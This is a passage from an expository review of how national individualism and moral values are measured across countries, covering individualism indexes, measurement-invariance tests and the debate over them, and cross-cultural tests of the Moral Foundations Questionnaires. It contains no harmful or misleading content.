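The most thorough reconstruction so far is by Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025), in *Individualism–Collectivism*. It covers 102 countries and territories with about 88 percent of the world's population. The team, which included Welzel and Minkov, defined individualism by three facets: freedom rather than conformity, tolerance of differences rather than exclusion, and equality rather than discrimination. They measured these with six subindices, again from the two big value surveys. The online supplement to their paper reports how closely each subindex correlates with the component that all six share:

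| Subindex | What the questions are about | Latest wave, 92 countries | Previous wave, 58 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childrearing for self-direction | Independence and imagination against obedience and faith | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Distance from traditional duties | Making parents proud, caring for them, religion | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Egalitarian beliefs | Women, immigrants and same-sex parents | 0.91 | 0.89 |
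| Equal trust | Trusting strangers and outsiders about as much as family | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Accepting diverse others | Homosexuals, immigrants or people of another race as neighbors | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Accepting diverse life choices | Abortion, divorce, euthanasia and similar matters | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The shared component explains 75 percent of the variation in the latest wave and 69 percent in the previous one. Gerlach and Eriksson's data for Hofstede's current questionnaire were far less coherent. A second component explains another 13 percent in the latest wave and mainly contrasts childrearing with the acceptance of neighbors, so some countries raise children for independence without being equally welcoming to outsiders. A single-factor model of all six subindices fit acceptably, but only after the team allowed two pairs of subindices to share variation beyond that factor.

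Akaliyski and colleagues describe the index's stability over time as excellent. The table's two columns support this for the structure of the dimension, which could stay stable even if individual countries' scores changed.

Some scores depend on estimates. Ten of the 102 countries had no data in the latest wave, so the team estimated their answers with regressions fitted to 48 other countries. These regressions explained 97 percent of the differences in how important people find religion, but only 47 percent of the differences in objections to neighbors of another race. In countries that took part, interviewers sometimes left out sensitive questions. Egypt has one of the three lowest scores, and its answers on homosexuality, casual sex and same-sex parents are all estimates.

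To test validity, Akaliyski and colleagues compared their index and Hofstede's individualism scores with 28 outside indicators in the same 56 to 58 countries. The new index correlated more strongly with every indicator. Its correlation with freedom from perceived corruption was 0.87, compared with 0.69 for Hofstede's scores, and its correlation with a measure of gender equality was 0.73, compared with 0.47. The 28 results are not independent, because most of the indicators measure some form of prosperity or good government. The index also includes questions about women's rights, which account for part of its correlation with gender equality. In a more demanding check, individualist countries were no more selfish, competitive or close to social breakdown than other countries, contrary to what critics of individualism often suppose.

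Sweden ranks first on the new individualism index with 75.7 points out of 100, and Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar rank last. *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025), a University of Sussex summary, reports that Japan and the United States are only 2.2 points apart. The two countries were also nearly level in the scores The Culture Factor adopted in 2023. Compared with the new index, Hofstede's scores overstated individualism in English-speaking countries by 27 points and collectivism in East Asia by 22.

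Harris also lists South Korea among the East Asian societies that now score highly. On the Institute for Futures Studies' map of the scores, South Korea has 48 and China 49, about the same as Russia and South Africa. East Asia is no longer at the collectivist end, but Japan's score doesn't represent the whole region.

### Whether shared questions explain the agreement

Akaliyski and colleagues also compared five measures of individualism, or of something close to it, across the 37 countries that had scores on all of them:

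| | Hofstede | Minkov | World Values Survey indexes, combined | GLOBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkov | 0.74 | | | |
| World Values Survey indexes, combined | 0.70 | 0.90 | | |
| GLOBE | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.83 | |
| Schwartz, autonomy | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The four newer measures correlate more strongly with each other (0.81 to 0.92) than with Hofstede's (0.70 to 0.79). These figures are imprecise because they are based on 37 countries. For example, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.55 to 0.86.

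Shared questions are a good explanation for the agreement between some pairs of indexes. Four of the five questions in Beugelsdijk and Welzel's individualism scale also appear in the new index: making parents proud, homosexuality, abortion, and jobs for nationals first. The map also uses questions about homosexuality, abortion, obedience and faith. Agreement among these three indexes therefore provides little independent confirmation, particularly as Welzel contributed to all of them.

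The 37-country table mostly avoids this problem by combining the indexes based on the World Values Survey into one measure. The other newer measures come from separate data. *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov, Dutt and colleagues, 2017) used the 2015 Hofstede Insights survey, GLOBE surveyed managers, and Schwartz surveyed mostly teachers and students. Even without the World Values Survey measure, the correlations among these three are 0.81 to 0.87, so surveys with different respondents and different questions rank countries in much the same order.

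All of these are questionnaires, however, and could share the same distortions if people in some countries understand or answer questions differently. This is unlikely to explain all of their agreement, because the new individualism index also has a correlation of 0.86 across 96 countries with the Global Collectivism Index, once the latter's direction is reversed. *Cultural collectivism, intimate partner violence, and women's mental health* describes the Global Collectivism Index as based on six demographic variables rather than on survey answers.

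### Individualism, wealth and institutions

Across 52 countries, the new index correlates at 0.86 with national income per person and at −0.91 with an index of state fragility. The second correlation is about as strong as the highest correlation between two measures of individualism. A language model given only data on how stable and effective each country's government is could rank the countries on individualism almost as well as one given data on what their people value.

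In a larger set of 93 countries, the correlation with income falls to 0.69, so the index is not simply a measure of income. Qatar, one of the richest countries in the world, scores 31, the same as Pakistan. Uruguay is much poorer than the United States, but both score 62.

Separating income from cultural heritage is harder, because the two go together. Inglehart and Welzel tried to do so for the two axes of their map, using income and the share of workers in industry on one side and cultural zones on the other:

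| Share of differences between countries explained by | Traditional to secular | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Economic factors alone | 33% | 76% |
| Cultural zones alone | 56% | 53% |
| Both together | 76% | 79% |

Knowing a country's cultural zone adds only 3 percentage points to the share of variation its economy explains on the survival axis, but 43 on the traditional axis. Older history doesn't settle whether culture or wealth explains the differences between countries either. Across the same 52 countries, a measure of how common Western family patterns were in 1850 correlates with both individualism (0.85) and income (0.77) today.

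Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) argued in *Individualism, Autonomy and Self-Expression* that economic development produces individualism by making people secure enough to care about freedom. On this view, the overlap between individualism and wealth is not a flaw, and controlling for wealth would remove the cause of individualism along with any confounding. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe what people in a country value, but it doesn't help a researcher show that individualism, rather than income or good courts, explains why two countries differ in some other respect.

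### What is left of the other dimensions

The one broad axis also appears in the map. Beugelsdijk and Welzel report that the 20 items behind the map's two dimensions yield only one dimension unless the researcher tells the software to extract two. They also cite Welzel's finding that two of Schwartz's dimensions are the map's axes rotated by 45 degrees. If so, autonomy increases along the diagonal from the corner with traditional and survival values to the corner with secular and self-expression values, which is also the line from poor countries to rich ones.

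A second dimension can still be useful. Without it, the map couldn't show that some formerly communist countries are secular but concerned with survival, or that the United States is unusually religious. But research teams disagree on what the second dimension should be. Inglehart and Welzel separate religion from self-expression, while Beugelsdijk and Welzel add joy and trust. *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (Minkov, 2018) keeps flexibility versus monumentalism.

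Beugelsdijk and Welzel's joy dimension correlates at 0.92 with Hofstede's indulgence, but it includes all three questions he used to measure indulgence, so the correlation shows little beyond that overlap. Their trust dimension is the most likely to measure something other than development, since it correlates at only 0.24 with national income, compared with 0.71 for their individualism dimension. But it uses only three questions, two about confidence in institutions and one about trusting other people. The question about other people fitted individualism better in the statistical analysis, and Beugelsdijk and Welzel moved it to trust on conceptual grounds. They found only two questions that correlated with Hofstede's masculinity, both weakly.

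## Testing whether a questionnaire means the same in every country

Some of the agreement between value surveys could come from errors they share. Psychologists look for such errors by testing measurement invariance. Most tests start from a simple model of how a person's answer comes about:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the researcher wants to know but can't observe, such as a person's tolerance of immigrants. The loading is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer of someone whose trait level is zero. The error is everything else that affects one person's answer on one occasion. Every item has its own loading and intercept, which researchers estimate with confirmatory factor analysis, based on how answers to several items vary together.

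Suppose that people in countries A and B are equally tolerant, with an average trait level of zero in both. An item has a loading of 0.8 in both countries, but its intercept is 3.0 in A and 3.4 in B, perhaps because the translation in B sounds milder. The average answers will equal these intercepts, so they will differ by 0.4. A researcher who assumes equal intercepts will attribute this gap to tolerance and estimate a trait difference of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If the trait has a standard deviation of 1, people in B will wrongly appear half a standard deviation more tolerant than people in A.

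A larger sample won't reduce the false difference, because only errors that vary from person to person average out. Adding items will, as long as they don't have the same problem. If the scale has four items with loadings of 0.8 and only this one is biased, the false difference shrinks to 0.125.

### What has to be equal

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe a ladder of requirements, each of which includes the ones above it in this table:

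| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings | Relationships, such as how the trait changes with age |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the trait |

If an item's loading were 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, the same rise in tolerance would move people's answers twice as far in A. Age could then seem to affect tolerance more in A than in B when it doesn't. Equal loadings prevent this error, but the intercepts can still differ. Country scores are averages, so comparing them requires scalar invariance or something close to it.

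To test for invariance, a researcher first fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country, then forces the loadings to be equal across countries, and then the intercepts too. Each added constraint makes the model fit the data less well. Researchers usually measure this loss with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. If CFI drops by more than about 0.01 at either step, they conclude that the added equality doesn't hold. Many also check RMSEA, a measure of misfit that is 0 for a perfect fit, and count a rise of more than 0.015 as evidence against invariance. An older significance test rejects equality because of even trivial differences when samples are large, as they are in international surveys.

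These cutoffs are rules of thumb for the model as a whole, so a failed test doesn't show how far off any one country's average is. Full invariance rarely holds in survey data, so researchers often settle for partial invariance, in which at least two items per trait have equal loadings and intercepts across countries. Leitgöb and colleagues cite simulations with conflicting results on whether this is enough.

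Passing the test doesn't prove that scores are comparable either. If every item in country B had a loading of 0.8 and an intercept 0.4 too high, the answers would look exactly like those of people who really are half a standard deviation more tolerant. The test can detect only items that behave differently from the others, so it misses a shift that affects every item in proportion to its loading.

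### Why equal traits can produce different answers

Translation is the most obvious cause, and it usually affects single items, which the tests can detect. Response styles are harder to catch because they can affect a whole questionnaire. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, imagines two countries where people are equally favorable toward something and answer on a four-point scale. If people in one country tend to choose the extreme option and people in the other avoid it, the averages will be close to 4 and close to 3. This gap is a third of the scale's range, even though opinions are the same. Sokolov adds that actual differences in response style between countries are often not large.

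Another style is agreeing with everything, and the standard defense is to include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement means less of the trait. Hofstede's formulas have a similar safeguard, because they subtract one average from another. If people in one country rate everything as more important, both averages move together and the difference stays the same. The World Values Survey questions on whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified have no such protection. All three run in the same direction, so a general reluctance to call anything justifiable would lower them all. (Language models have answering habits too, which complicates giving them human questionnaires.)

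In 2002, Steven Heine and colleagues described the reference-group effect. People who rate their own punctuality or cooperativeness tend to compare themselves with the people around them, mostly compatriots. Someone who is usually five minutes late may feel unpunctual in Zurich but very punctual in a city where being half an hour late is normal. If everyone did this consistently, all countries would have similar average ratings however much their people's behavior differed.

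Heine's team found that experts considered East Asians more collectivist than North Americans, while questionnaires didn't show the difference. Experts can share a stereotype, so this mismatch alone doesn't discredit the questionnaires. But the expected differences also grew when the researchers changed whom respondents compared themselves with, which is harder to dismiss. This comparison effect should be weaker for questions that don't ask people to rate themselves, such as whether abortion is justifiable. The newer individualism indexes rely heavily on such questions, so the effect doesn't easily explain Japan's high position on them.

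### Methods that tolerate small differences

Exact equality across 60 countries is a strict requirement, and small differences may do no harm. In the approximate Bayesian method, the researcher assumes in advance that loadings and intercepts differ slightly between countries and that these differences follow a normal distribution around zero. A variance of 0.01 means about 95 percent of the differences should lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The researcher then checks whether the data are compatible with this assumption. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend the method when there are many small differences that cancel out. When differences are large or systematic, the method pulls unusual countries' values toward the average and distorts other countries' values.

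The alignment method starts from a model in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. It then finds the country averages that make as many items as possible work the same way across countries, even if this leaves a few large differences instead of many small ones. As a rule of thumb, the method works if fewer than 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts truly differ, though it has also worked in simulations where half of them did.

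Whether the simplest explanation is true matters more than the percentage. Suppose a scale has four items with equal loadings, and poor translation has raised three of the intercepts in one country by the same amount. The alignment method will treat the three bad items as correct and the good one as the exception, because that requires only one exception, and its estimate of the country's average will be wrong.

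### Tests of the World Values Survey indexes

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) tested both axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map and two newer indexes by Welzel, using World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the values were mostly not comparable "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". Their evidence was narrower than this suggests. Sokolov points out that they could not estimate a model for all 98 countries. For one of Welzel's indexes, they used eleven of the twelve items and reported results for only four of his ten cultural zones, three of which were represented by a single country each.

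Sokolov repeated the test of that index with all twelve items and all ten zones. Welzel developed the index from the map's self-expression axis to measure what he calls emancipative values. The items fall into four groups: autonomy (qualities people want in children), choice (homosexuality, abortion and divorce), equality (between men and women) and voice (free speech and a say in decisions).

When the data from 306,406 respondents in 99 countries were pooled, the model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.905. Sokolov considers this fit not decidedly unacceptable, but a sign that the model is clearly wrong somewhere. The results by zone were a bigger problem. The online supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* gives each item's standardized loading in each zone for 2010–2014. Standardized loadings normally don't exceed 1, and researchers usually want them to be at least 0.3.

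| Item | Lowest loading | Highest loading | Zones where Sokolov had to drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence in children | 0.11 (China, Japan and neighbors) | 0.79 (western ex-communist countries) | 0 |
| Obedience in children, reversed | 0.08 (western ex-communist countries) | 0.92 (Islamic East) | 0 |
| Men's priority for scarce jobs, reversed | 0.12 (Latin America) | 0.55 (Islamic East) | 3 |
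| Protecting free speech | −0.33 (sub-Saharan Africa) | 0.58 (English-speaking countries overseas) | 5 |
| Homosexuality justifiable | 0.52 (Orthodox East) | 0.87 (English-speaking countries overseas) | 0 |
| Abortion justifiable | 0.56 (Latin America) | 0.91 (sub-Saharan Africa) | 0 |
| Divorce justifiable | 0.46 (Islamic East) | 0.84 (Protestant Europe) | 0 |

The index fails even the configural test, because some items that belong to it in one zone are only weakly related to it, or related in the wrong direction, in another. This is a serious problem for any score that relies on all twelve items. Part of the failure may come from the question format. For voice, people choose their first and second priorities from a list, and ordinary factor analysis doesn't suit such answers because choosing one goal means passing over another. But equality, which uses ordinary agreement questions, failed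 too. Another team used a method designed for ranked answers and still found that the voice questions weren't comparable across ten Western European countries.

Only the choice items formed a coherent scale everywhere, but they failed the exact test by a wide margin. Their CFI fell from 1.000 to 0.911 when loadings were held equal across the ten zones, and to 0.557 when intercepts were held equal too. They passed the approximate Bayesian test, and Sokolov concluded that countries can be compared on choice.

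This conclusion is weaker than his negative findings. He allowed a variance of 0.01, but the loading for homosexuality in the Orthodox zone was still 0.46 below average, more than twice as far as that variance would normally allow. The result also depended on which item he used to fix the scale. When he used homosexuality, the model failed until he raised the variance to 0.05. Leitgöb and colleagues also report that the fit measure he relied on isn't suited to comparing models with different assumed variances.

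Tests across individual countries gave mixed results. With a variance of 0.05, choice passed in four of six survey waves, was borderline in the 2010–2014 wave and failed in the 1999–2004 wave. The fit in those two waves became acceptable when Sokolov removed the worst-fitting countries, all of them Muslim (four in the earlier wave and six in the later one). In the 1999–2004 wave, the unstandardized loading for homosexuality was 0.01 in Pakistan and 0.22 in Bangladesh, compared with an average of 0.63. Sokolov suggests this is because Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits abortion and divorce under some conditions. If so, the questions work properly, but attitudes that are closely related elsewhere are less so in these countries.

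The individualism scores that Minkov and Kaasa added from the World Values Survey rest on these same three questions. The questions are the best-tested part of the survey, but the scores are least secure for Muslim countries. For countries in general, how the averages are calculated matters moderately. Simple averages on choice correlated with those from Sokolov's model at 0.91 to 0.94 in three of the four waves he compared, and at 0.82 in the 1999–2004 wave.

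### The dispute over what a failed test proves

Welzel doesn't accept that such results count against his index. Replying to Alemán and Woods, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) argued in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that items can be entirely unrelated among individuals and still form an index that is strongly linked to other country-level measures. They wanted those links to replace agreement between items as the main test of validity. By their estimate, their indexes explain 60 to 80 percent of the differences between about 100 countries in development, cultural heritage and institutional performance.

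Welzel and Inglehart also denied that their index measures a single underlying trait. Such a trait would make the items vary together, just as the temperature of a room makes two thermometers in it agree. They instead consider emancipative values a total defined as the sum of its items, like a decathlon score, so they see no reason to expect the items to vary together in the same way everywhere.

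The political sociologist Maksim Rudnev, who had tried to test an earlier index, objected in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that such totals are ambiguous. A score of 0.5 could mean tolerance of homosexuality without support for children's independence, the reverse, or a moderate level of both. Welzel replied, in a response Rudnev (2016) posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, that demanding coherence leads scholars to reject measures with strong and important links to the outside world.

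Even if the index is treated as a total, its items still have to be comparable across countries. Decathlon totals can't be used to compare athletes if one stadium has a faulty tape measure. Sokolov makes the same point about indexes, and adds that Welzel and Inglehart's own theory depends on individuals. In their account, prosperity changes what people want, and people then push for democracy, so the index has to measure the same values among people in each country.

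Sokolov also tried to show that bias could produce the strong correlations between country averages. He simulated 100 groups with two attitudes that correlated at 0.25, then added related biases to the group averages. This raised the correlation between groups to 0.55. But he assigned people to groups at random, so the groups differed only by chance, and his biases were slightly larger than those chance differences. Real countries differ far more than that on abortion or divorce. The simulation therefore shows that bias can inflate a correlation, but it is little help in estimating how much bias inflates correlations between real countries.

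His test with real data is more useful. Countries that score high on choice tend to have a smaller share of people who say they would fight for their country. The correlation was −0.50 with simple averages and −0.44 with averages from the Bayesian model, so the simple averages overstated the correlation by about 13 percent. He also found that choice and equality alone explained 66 percent of the differences in an index of effective democracy, compared with 69 percent for all four components. The full index's strong link to democracy therefore doesn't validate the other two components, autonomy and voice, which add almost nothing to it.

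Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) resumed the argument in *Non-invariance?*, published in *Sociological Methods & Research*. They argued that much non-invariance arises arithmetically because answer scales have a lowest and a highest option. When a country's average is near either end, the answers have little room to vary together. Suppose that 5 percent of people in a country accept homosexuality and 50 percent accept divorce. Even if everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce, the two answers can't correlate at more than 0.23. If 50 percent accepted each, the correlation could reach 1. A test could therefore find a difference between two countries even if their people understand both questions the same way.

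In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) replied that factor analysis for ordered categories already exists. This method assumes a continuous attitude behind the answers and estimates where people switch from one option to the next. In the example above, it would recover the perfect relationship. Meuleman and colleagues also objected that using links to outside variables to test comparability is circular, because those links can be trusted only if the scores are comparable.

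Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, took a middle position. They agreed that these tests can mislead when the data violate their assumptions, but argued that the expected correlations can themselves contain bias. Their evidence was earlier research on intelligence and response styles, two simulations, and data on choice, the component that Sokolov considered comparable.

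Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) restated their case in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that different group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. They maintained that this non-invariance does not weaken the index's power to explain and predict.

Welzel is right that a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. His argument may explain some of Sokolov's results for Muslim countries. Sokolov's Bayesian program treated the ten-point scales as continuous and normally distributed, but answers in most countries cluster at "never justifiable", and this mismatch could push a loading toward zero. The argument can't explain all of the results, though. In the ten-zone test, Sokolov used a method for ordered categories on nine of the twelve items, as Meuleman and colleagues recommend, and the loadings still differed enormously.

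The claim that non-invariance is harmless is much weaker. If people in poorer countries tend to choose the low end of a scale for reasons unrelated to their values, this bias will strengthen an index's correlation with national income. The correlation would then look like evidence of validity, even though part of it came from bias. Comparing the index with data that don't come from questionnaires is a safer test, provided those data measure the trait itself rather than wealth. The newest individualism index closely matches the Global Collectivism Index, which is built from demographic data. This is good evidence that the individualism index orders countries broadly correctly, but about a quarter of the variation is unexplained, which is enough to misplace some countries badly.

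Psychologists have since had the same debate. Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace invariance testing to concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, where someone can lose out on a job because of a biased test. In a talk of nearly the same title, Kusano argued that measures of culture don't need invariance if they predict outside facts at the group level. Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, agreed that failing the test shouldn't automatically rule out a comparison, but doubted that correlations with outside indexes can settle whether the comparison is valid. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) likewise calls invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of countries.

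How much invariance a researcher needs depends on what the scores are for. A study of whether richer countries are more individualist can still reach the right answer if a few countries' scores are wrong, but a benchmark that compares a language model with a single country depends on that country's score being right. That makes the benchmark more like a hiring test than a study of 100 countries, so Kusano's argument for relaxing the invariance requirement doesn't apply to it.

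### A ranking of trust in scientists

In 2025, a large international team published a comparison of how trustworthy people consider scientists, based on 69,534 respondents in 68 countries and regions. Their twelve-item scale covered four aspects of trustworthiness. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalyzed the data and found metric but not scalar invariance, so the averages weren't strictly comparable. A partial-invariance model didn't produce a solution. The alignment method, a statistical technique for comparing groups, gave usable results for only two of the four aspects, benevolence and openness.

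Yang and Ma then re-ranked the countries using the aligned scores for those two aspects. The new ranking correlated at 0.97 with the original, but 62 of the 68 countries changed places. Half of all countries moved by three places or more, and one moved by 15. In the original study, people with populist attitudes toward science trusted scientists less, but this relationship was no longer significant with the aligned scores.

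Most of the change came from dropping two aspects, not from correcting for non-invariance. When Yang and Ma used simple averages for the same two aspects, without alignment, 62 countries again changed rank, also by a median of three places. Adding alignment then moved 36 countries, typically by one place, though one moved by 11. The weaker link with populism also appeared without alignment. The correction therefore made little difference where it worked, but the size of the error in the other two aspects is unknown.

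## Moral foundations across countries

Questionnaires about morality have the same comparability problems as questionnaires about values, and researchers have tested those based on moral foundations theory especially often. According to the theory, cultures build different moral rules on the same few concerns and weight those concerns differently. For example, Richard Shweder found that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Westerners generally see nothing wrong with either. In the theory, the Brahmins' rule is a local application of purity, a concern Westerners can also have.

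To count as a foundation, a concern should come up often when people judge others, trigger quick emotional reactions, be widespread across cultures, show signs of being innate, and fit an existing evolutionary explanation. The theory's developers have never insisted on a fixed number, so finding six or seven foundations would not by itself refute the theory. In 2013 they wrote that there might be 74 foundations or only five, "but certainly more than one".

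Either the theory or its questionnaire can also fail without the other. Psychologists test the questionnaire by checking whether the answers form the expected factors, meaning groups of items whose answers rise and fall together from person to person. If everyone in a country condemned cruelty equally strongly, answers about cruelty would hardly vary and couldn't form a factor, even though everyone shared the concern. Even if the answers did form the five expected factors, that wouldn't show that any of the five concerns is innate.

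### The first questionnaire

Jesse Graham and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1) in 2011. It has 30 items in two parts, all rated from 0 to 5. In the relevance part, people rate how much different considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the judgments part, they rate how strongly they agree with moral statements. The examples below paraphrase the original items, several of which appear in *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*.

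| Foundation | Relevance: "whether or not..." | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Care | someone suffered emotionally | Compassion for the suffering is the most crucial virtue |
| Fairness | some people were treated differently from others | Laws should above all treat everyone fairly |
| Loyalty | someone's action showed love of country | Being a team player matters more than expressing oneself |
| Authority | someone conformed to society's traditions | Children need to learn respect for authority |
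| Purity (or sanctity) | someone acted as God would approve | Disgusting acts are wrong even if they harm no one |

Each foundation's score is the average of its six items. A 20-item short form keeps four items per foundation, two from each part. Graham's team called care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" foundations because they hold groups together.

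In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Several teams have replicated this result. But Graham's team tested the questionnaire on volunteers who had found an English-language academic website, YourMorals.org. About 80 percent were American, and about 95 percent came from Western industrialized democracies. In these data, a model with five factors fit better than models with one or two. The team also found that participants from Asia scored higher than Westerners on loyalty and purity, but the differences were small. Asians who visit such a website are also unlikely to be typical of their countries.

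### Whether the five factors reappear

Researchers usually call a model's fit acceptable if the comparative fit index (CFI) is above 0.90, and good if it is above 0.95. For the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), where lower is better, the limits are 0.08 and 0.06.

Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier tested the short form of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with about 8,000 students in 27 countries. They divided the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise the model on one set and check the revision on another. In every country of the first set, the five-factor model produced a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that the answers don't distinguish the two. They then reassigned items to fit the first set's data. The revised model ran in six countries of the second set and two of the third. Among those six,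 CFI, a measure of model fit, was above 0.90 only in Morocco.

They also tested the revised model for invariance in the six countries where it had run. CFI fell from 0.870 to 0.819 when they held loadings equal across countries, and to 0.621 when they also held intercepts equal, so the countries' averages were not comparable. Poor data can't easily explain this, because two other questionnaires worked better with the same respondents.

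Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached the opposite conclusion using the same short form. They divided 30 societies into WEIRD and non-WEIRD groups and found five factors in both. But the items' loadings differed between the groups, so by the usual rules the groups' averages weren't comparable.

Some of the failures come from Western countries. Craig Harper and Darren Rhodes could not recover the five factors in Britain, and suggested that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, might describe the answers. Don Davis and colleagues found that the five-factor model fit poorly in an American sample with more Black participants than earlier studies had. When they compared Black and White students one foundation at a time, the loadings matched but the intercepts didn't. A difference between the two groups' average scores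 could therefore come from the questionnaire, even though they share a country and answered in the same language.

A Belgian study is the most useful for separating the theory from the questionnaire. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave 1,496 students in Ghent Dutch versions of two measures of the same five foundations, the MFQ-1 short form and the Sacredness Scale. The Sacredness Scale asks how much money people would want for violating a foundation, for example by kicking a dog hard in the head.

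| Number of factors in the model | CFI, MFQ-1 short form | CFI, Sacredness Scale |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Two (individualizing, binding) | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Three (care and fairness, loyalty and authority, purity) | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Five | No solution | 0.94 |

The same students' answers fit the theory far better on the Sacredness Scale, so much of the trouble must come from the MFQ-1's items. But the better fit is weak support for five separate foundations, because a single factor fits the Sacredness Scale almost as well. The scale's factors also overlap heavily, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.84 in the three-factor model.

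Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tried to fix the MFQ-1 model using five studies with 11,496 participants. None of the earlier models fit adequately. Their model kept care and fairness, but split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and separated purity from sanctity. It also included a general factor, which they interpreted partly as a tendency to agree with everything.

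### How the same questionnaire can pass and fail

Some studies test whether five factors fit better than one or two, while others test whether five factors fit well. Tests in New Zealand, Sweden and Turkey found that the five-factor model fit best of those compared, but *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) points out that its fit in these and similar studies was well below the usual standards. Reviewers can therefore count such a study as a success or a failure, depending on which test they apply.

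How well a model appears to fit also depends on the fit index. In Ghent, the three-factor model for the MFQ-1 had an RMSEA of 0.081, just outside the acceptable range, but a CFI of 0.72, which is very poor.

The way researchers group countries can also change the conclusion. Iurino and Saucier's 27-country study estimated a separate model for each country, with 139 to 411 students in each, while Doğruyol and colleagues pooled countries into two large groups. Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but it also hides differences within each group, since two countries that deviate in opposite directions can average out to a normal-looking pattern. Anyone using country scores needs to know whether the questionnaire works in each country, which the 27-country study tests more directly.

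However, the short form puts the model at a disadvantage. It has only two items per foundation in each format, and people may answer all the relevance items alike because they share a format. Iurino and Saucier also couldn't randomize the order of the items, which may have strengthened the correlations between neighboring ones. They acknowledged that the 30-item version might have done better.

### What the second questionnaire changed

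Mohammad Atari, Jonathan Haidt and their colleagues wrote new items for the MFQ-2 rather than revising the old ones. They began with 116 and discarded those that repeated others or performed badly in samples from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador or China. The final version has 36 statements, which people rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). They dropped the relevance part because its items had lowered reliability, and the purity item about God's approval because it had partly measured religiousness.

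Equality and proportionality replaced the single fairness foundation. Equality means equal treatment and equal outcomes, while proportionality means rewards that match people's merit or contribution. Someone can care about both or neither. Across 19 countries, the two scores had an average correlation of 0.21, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. These weak correlations are good evidence that a single fairness score had mixed different attitudes, and their range suggests that the distinction is sharper in some countries than in others.

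The main test used these 19 countries. About 205 people in each took the survey in a local or other widely used language, and the samples were balanced by age, gender and politics. But the participants came from online survey panels, whose members in poor countries may be far from typical.

In the pooled data, a six-factor model fit very well, with a CFI of 0.979, but it was lenient because it let every item relate to all six factors. A stricter model, in which each item belonged to one foundation, had a CFI of 0.896 across the 19 countries. Atari and colleagues called this strong evidence that the same structure holds everywhere.

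In the online supplement, Atari and colleagues report weaker results for single countries. CFIs ranged from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates, and only the Emirates and New Zealand reached 0.90. After they let 21 pairs of items share variation beyond their foundation, eight countries reached 0.90 and none reached 0.95. RMSEA was acceptable throughout. A 36-item model is demanding for samples this small, so the low CFIs don't prove that the structure is wrong, but they don't support calling it firmly established in each country.

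To compare averages, the team used the alignment method. Almost all loadings were equal. The intercepts varied more:

| Foundation | Example of an item, paraphrased | Share of intercepts that differed | Cronbach's alpha across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Caring for people who have suffered is a virtue | 5.3% | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Equality | The world would be better if everyone made the same money | 21.9% | 0.79 to 0.91 |
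| Proportionality | Hardworking people should end up with more money | 11.4% | 0.68 to 0.89 |
| Loyalty | Children should learn to be loyal to their country | 24.6% | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Authority | Children should learn respect for authority | 16.7% | 0.72 to 0.87 |
| Purity | Chastity is an important virtue | 39.5% | 0.65 to 0.80 |

Atari and colleagues set the limit at 25 percent and concluded that countries can be compared on every foundation except purity. One more deviating intercept out of 114 would have put loyalty over the limit. A limit of 20 percent would also have excluded loyalty and equality, while counting loadings and intercepts together would have brought purity down to 21 percent, below the limit. Small samples make differences hard to detect, so the true shares may be higher.

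Another problem is that a high national purity score may reflect views on sexual morality more than purity in the theory's wider sense. The three items most closely related to the purity factor concern chastity, virginity before marriage and sexual fetishes. The items about natural medicine, foul language and treating the body as a temple are only weakly related to it.

### How the foundations hang together

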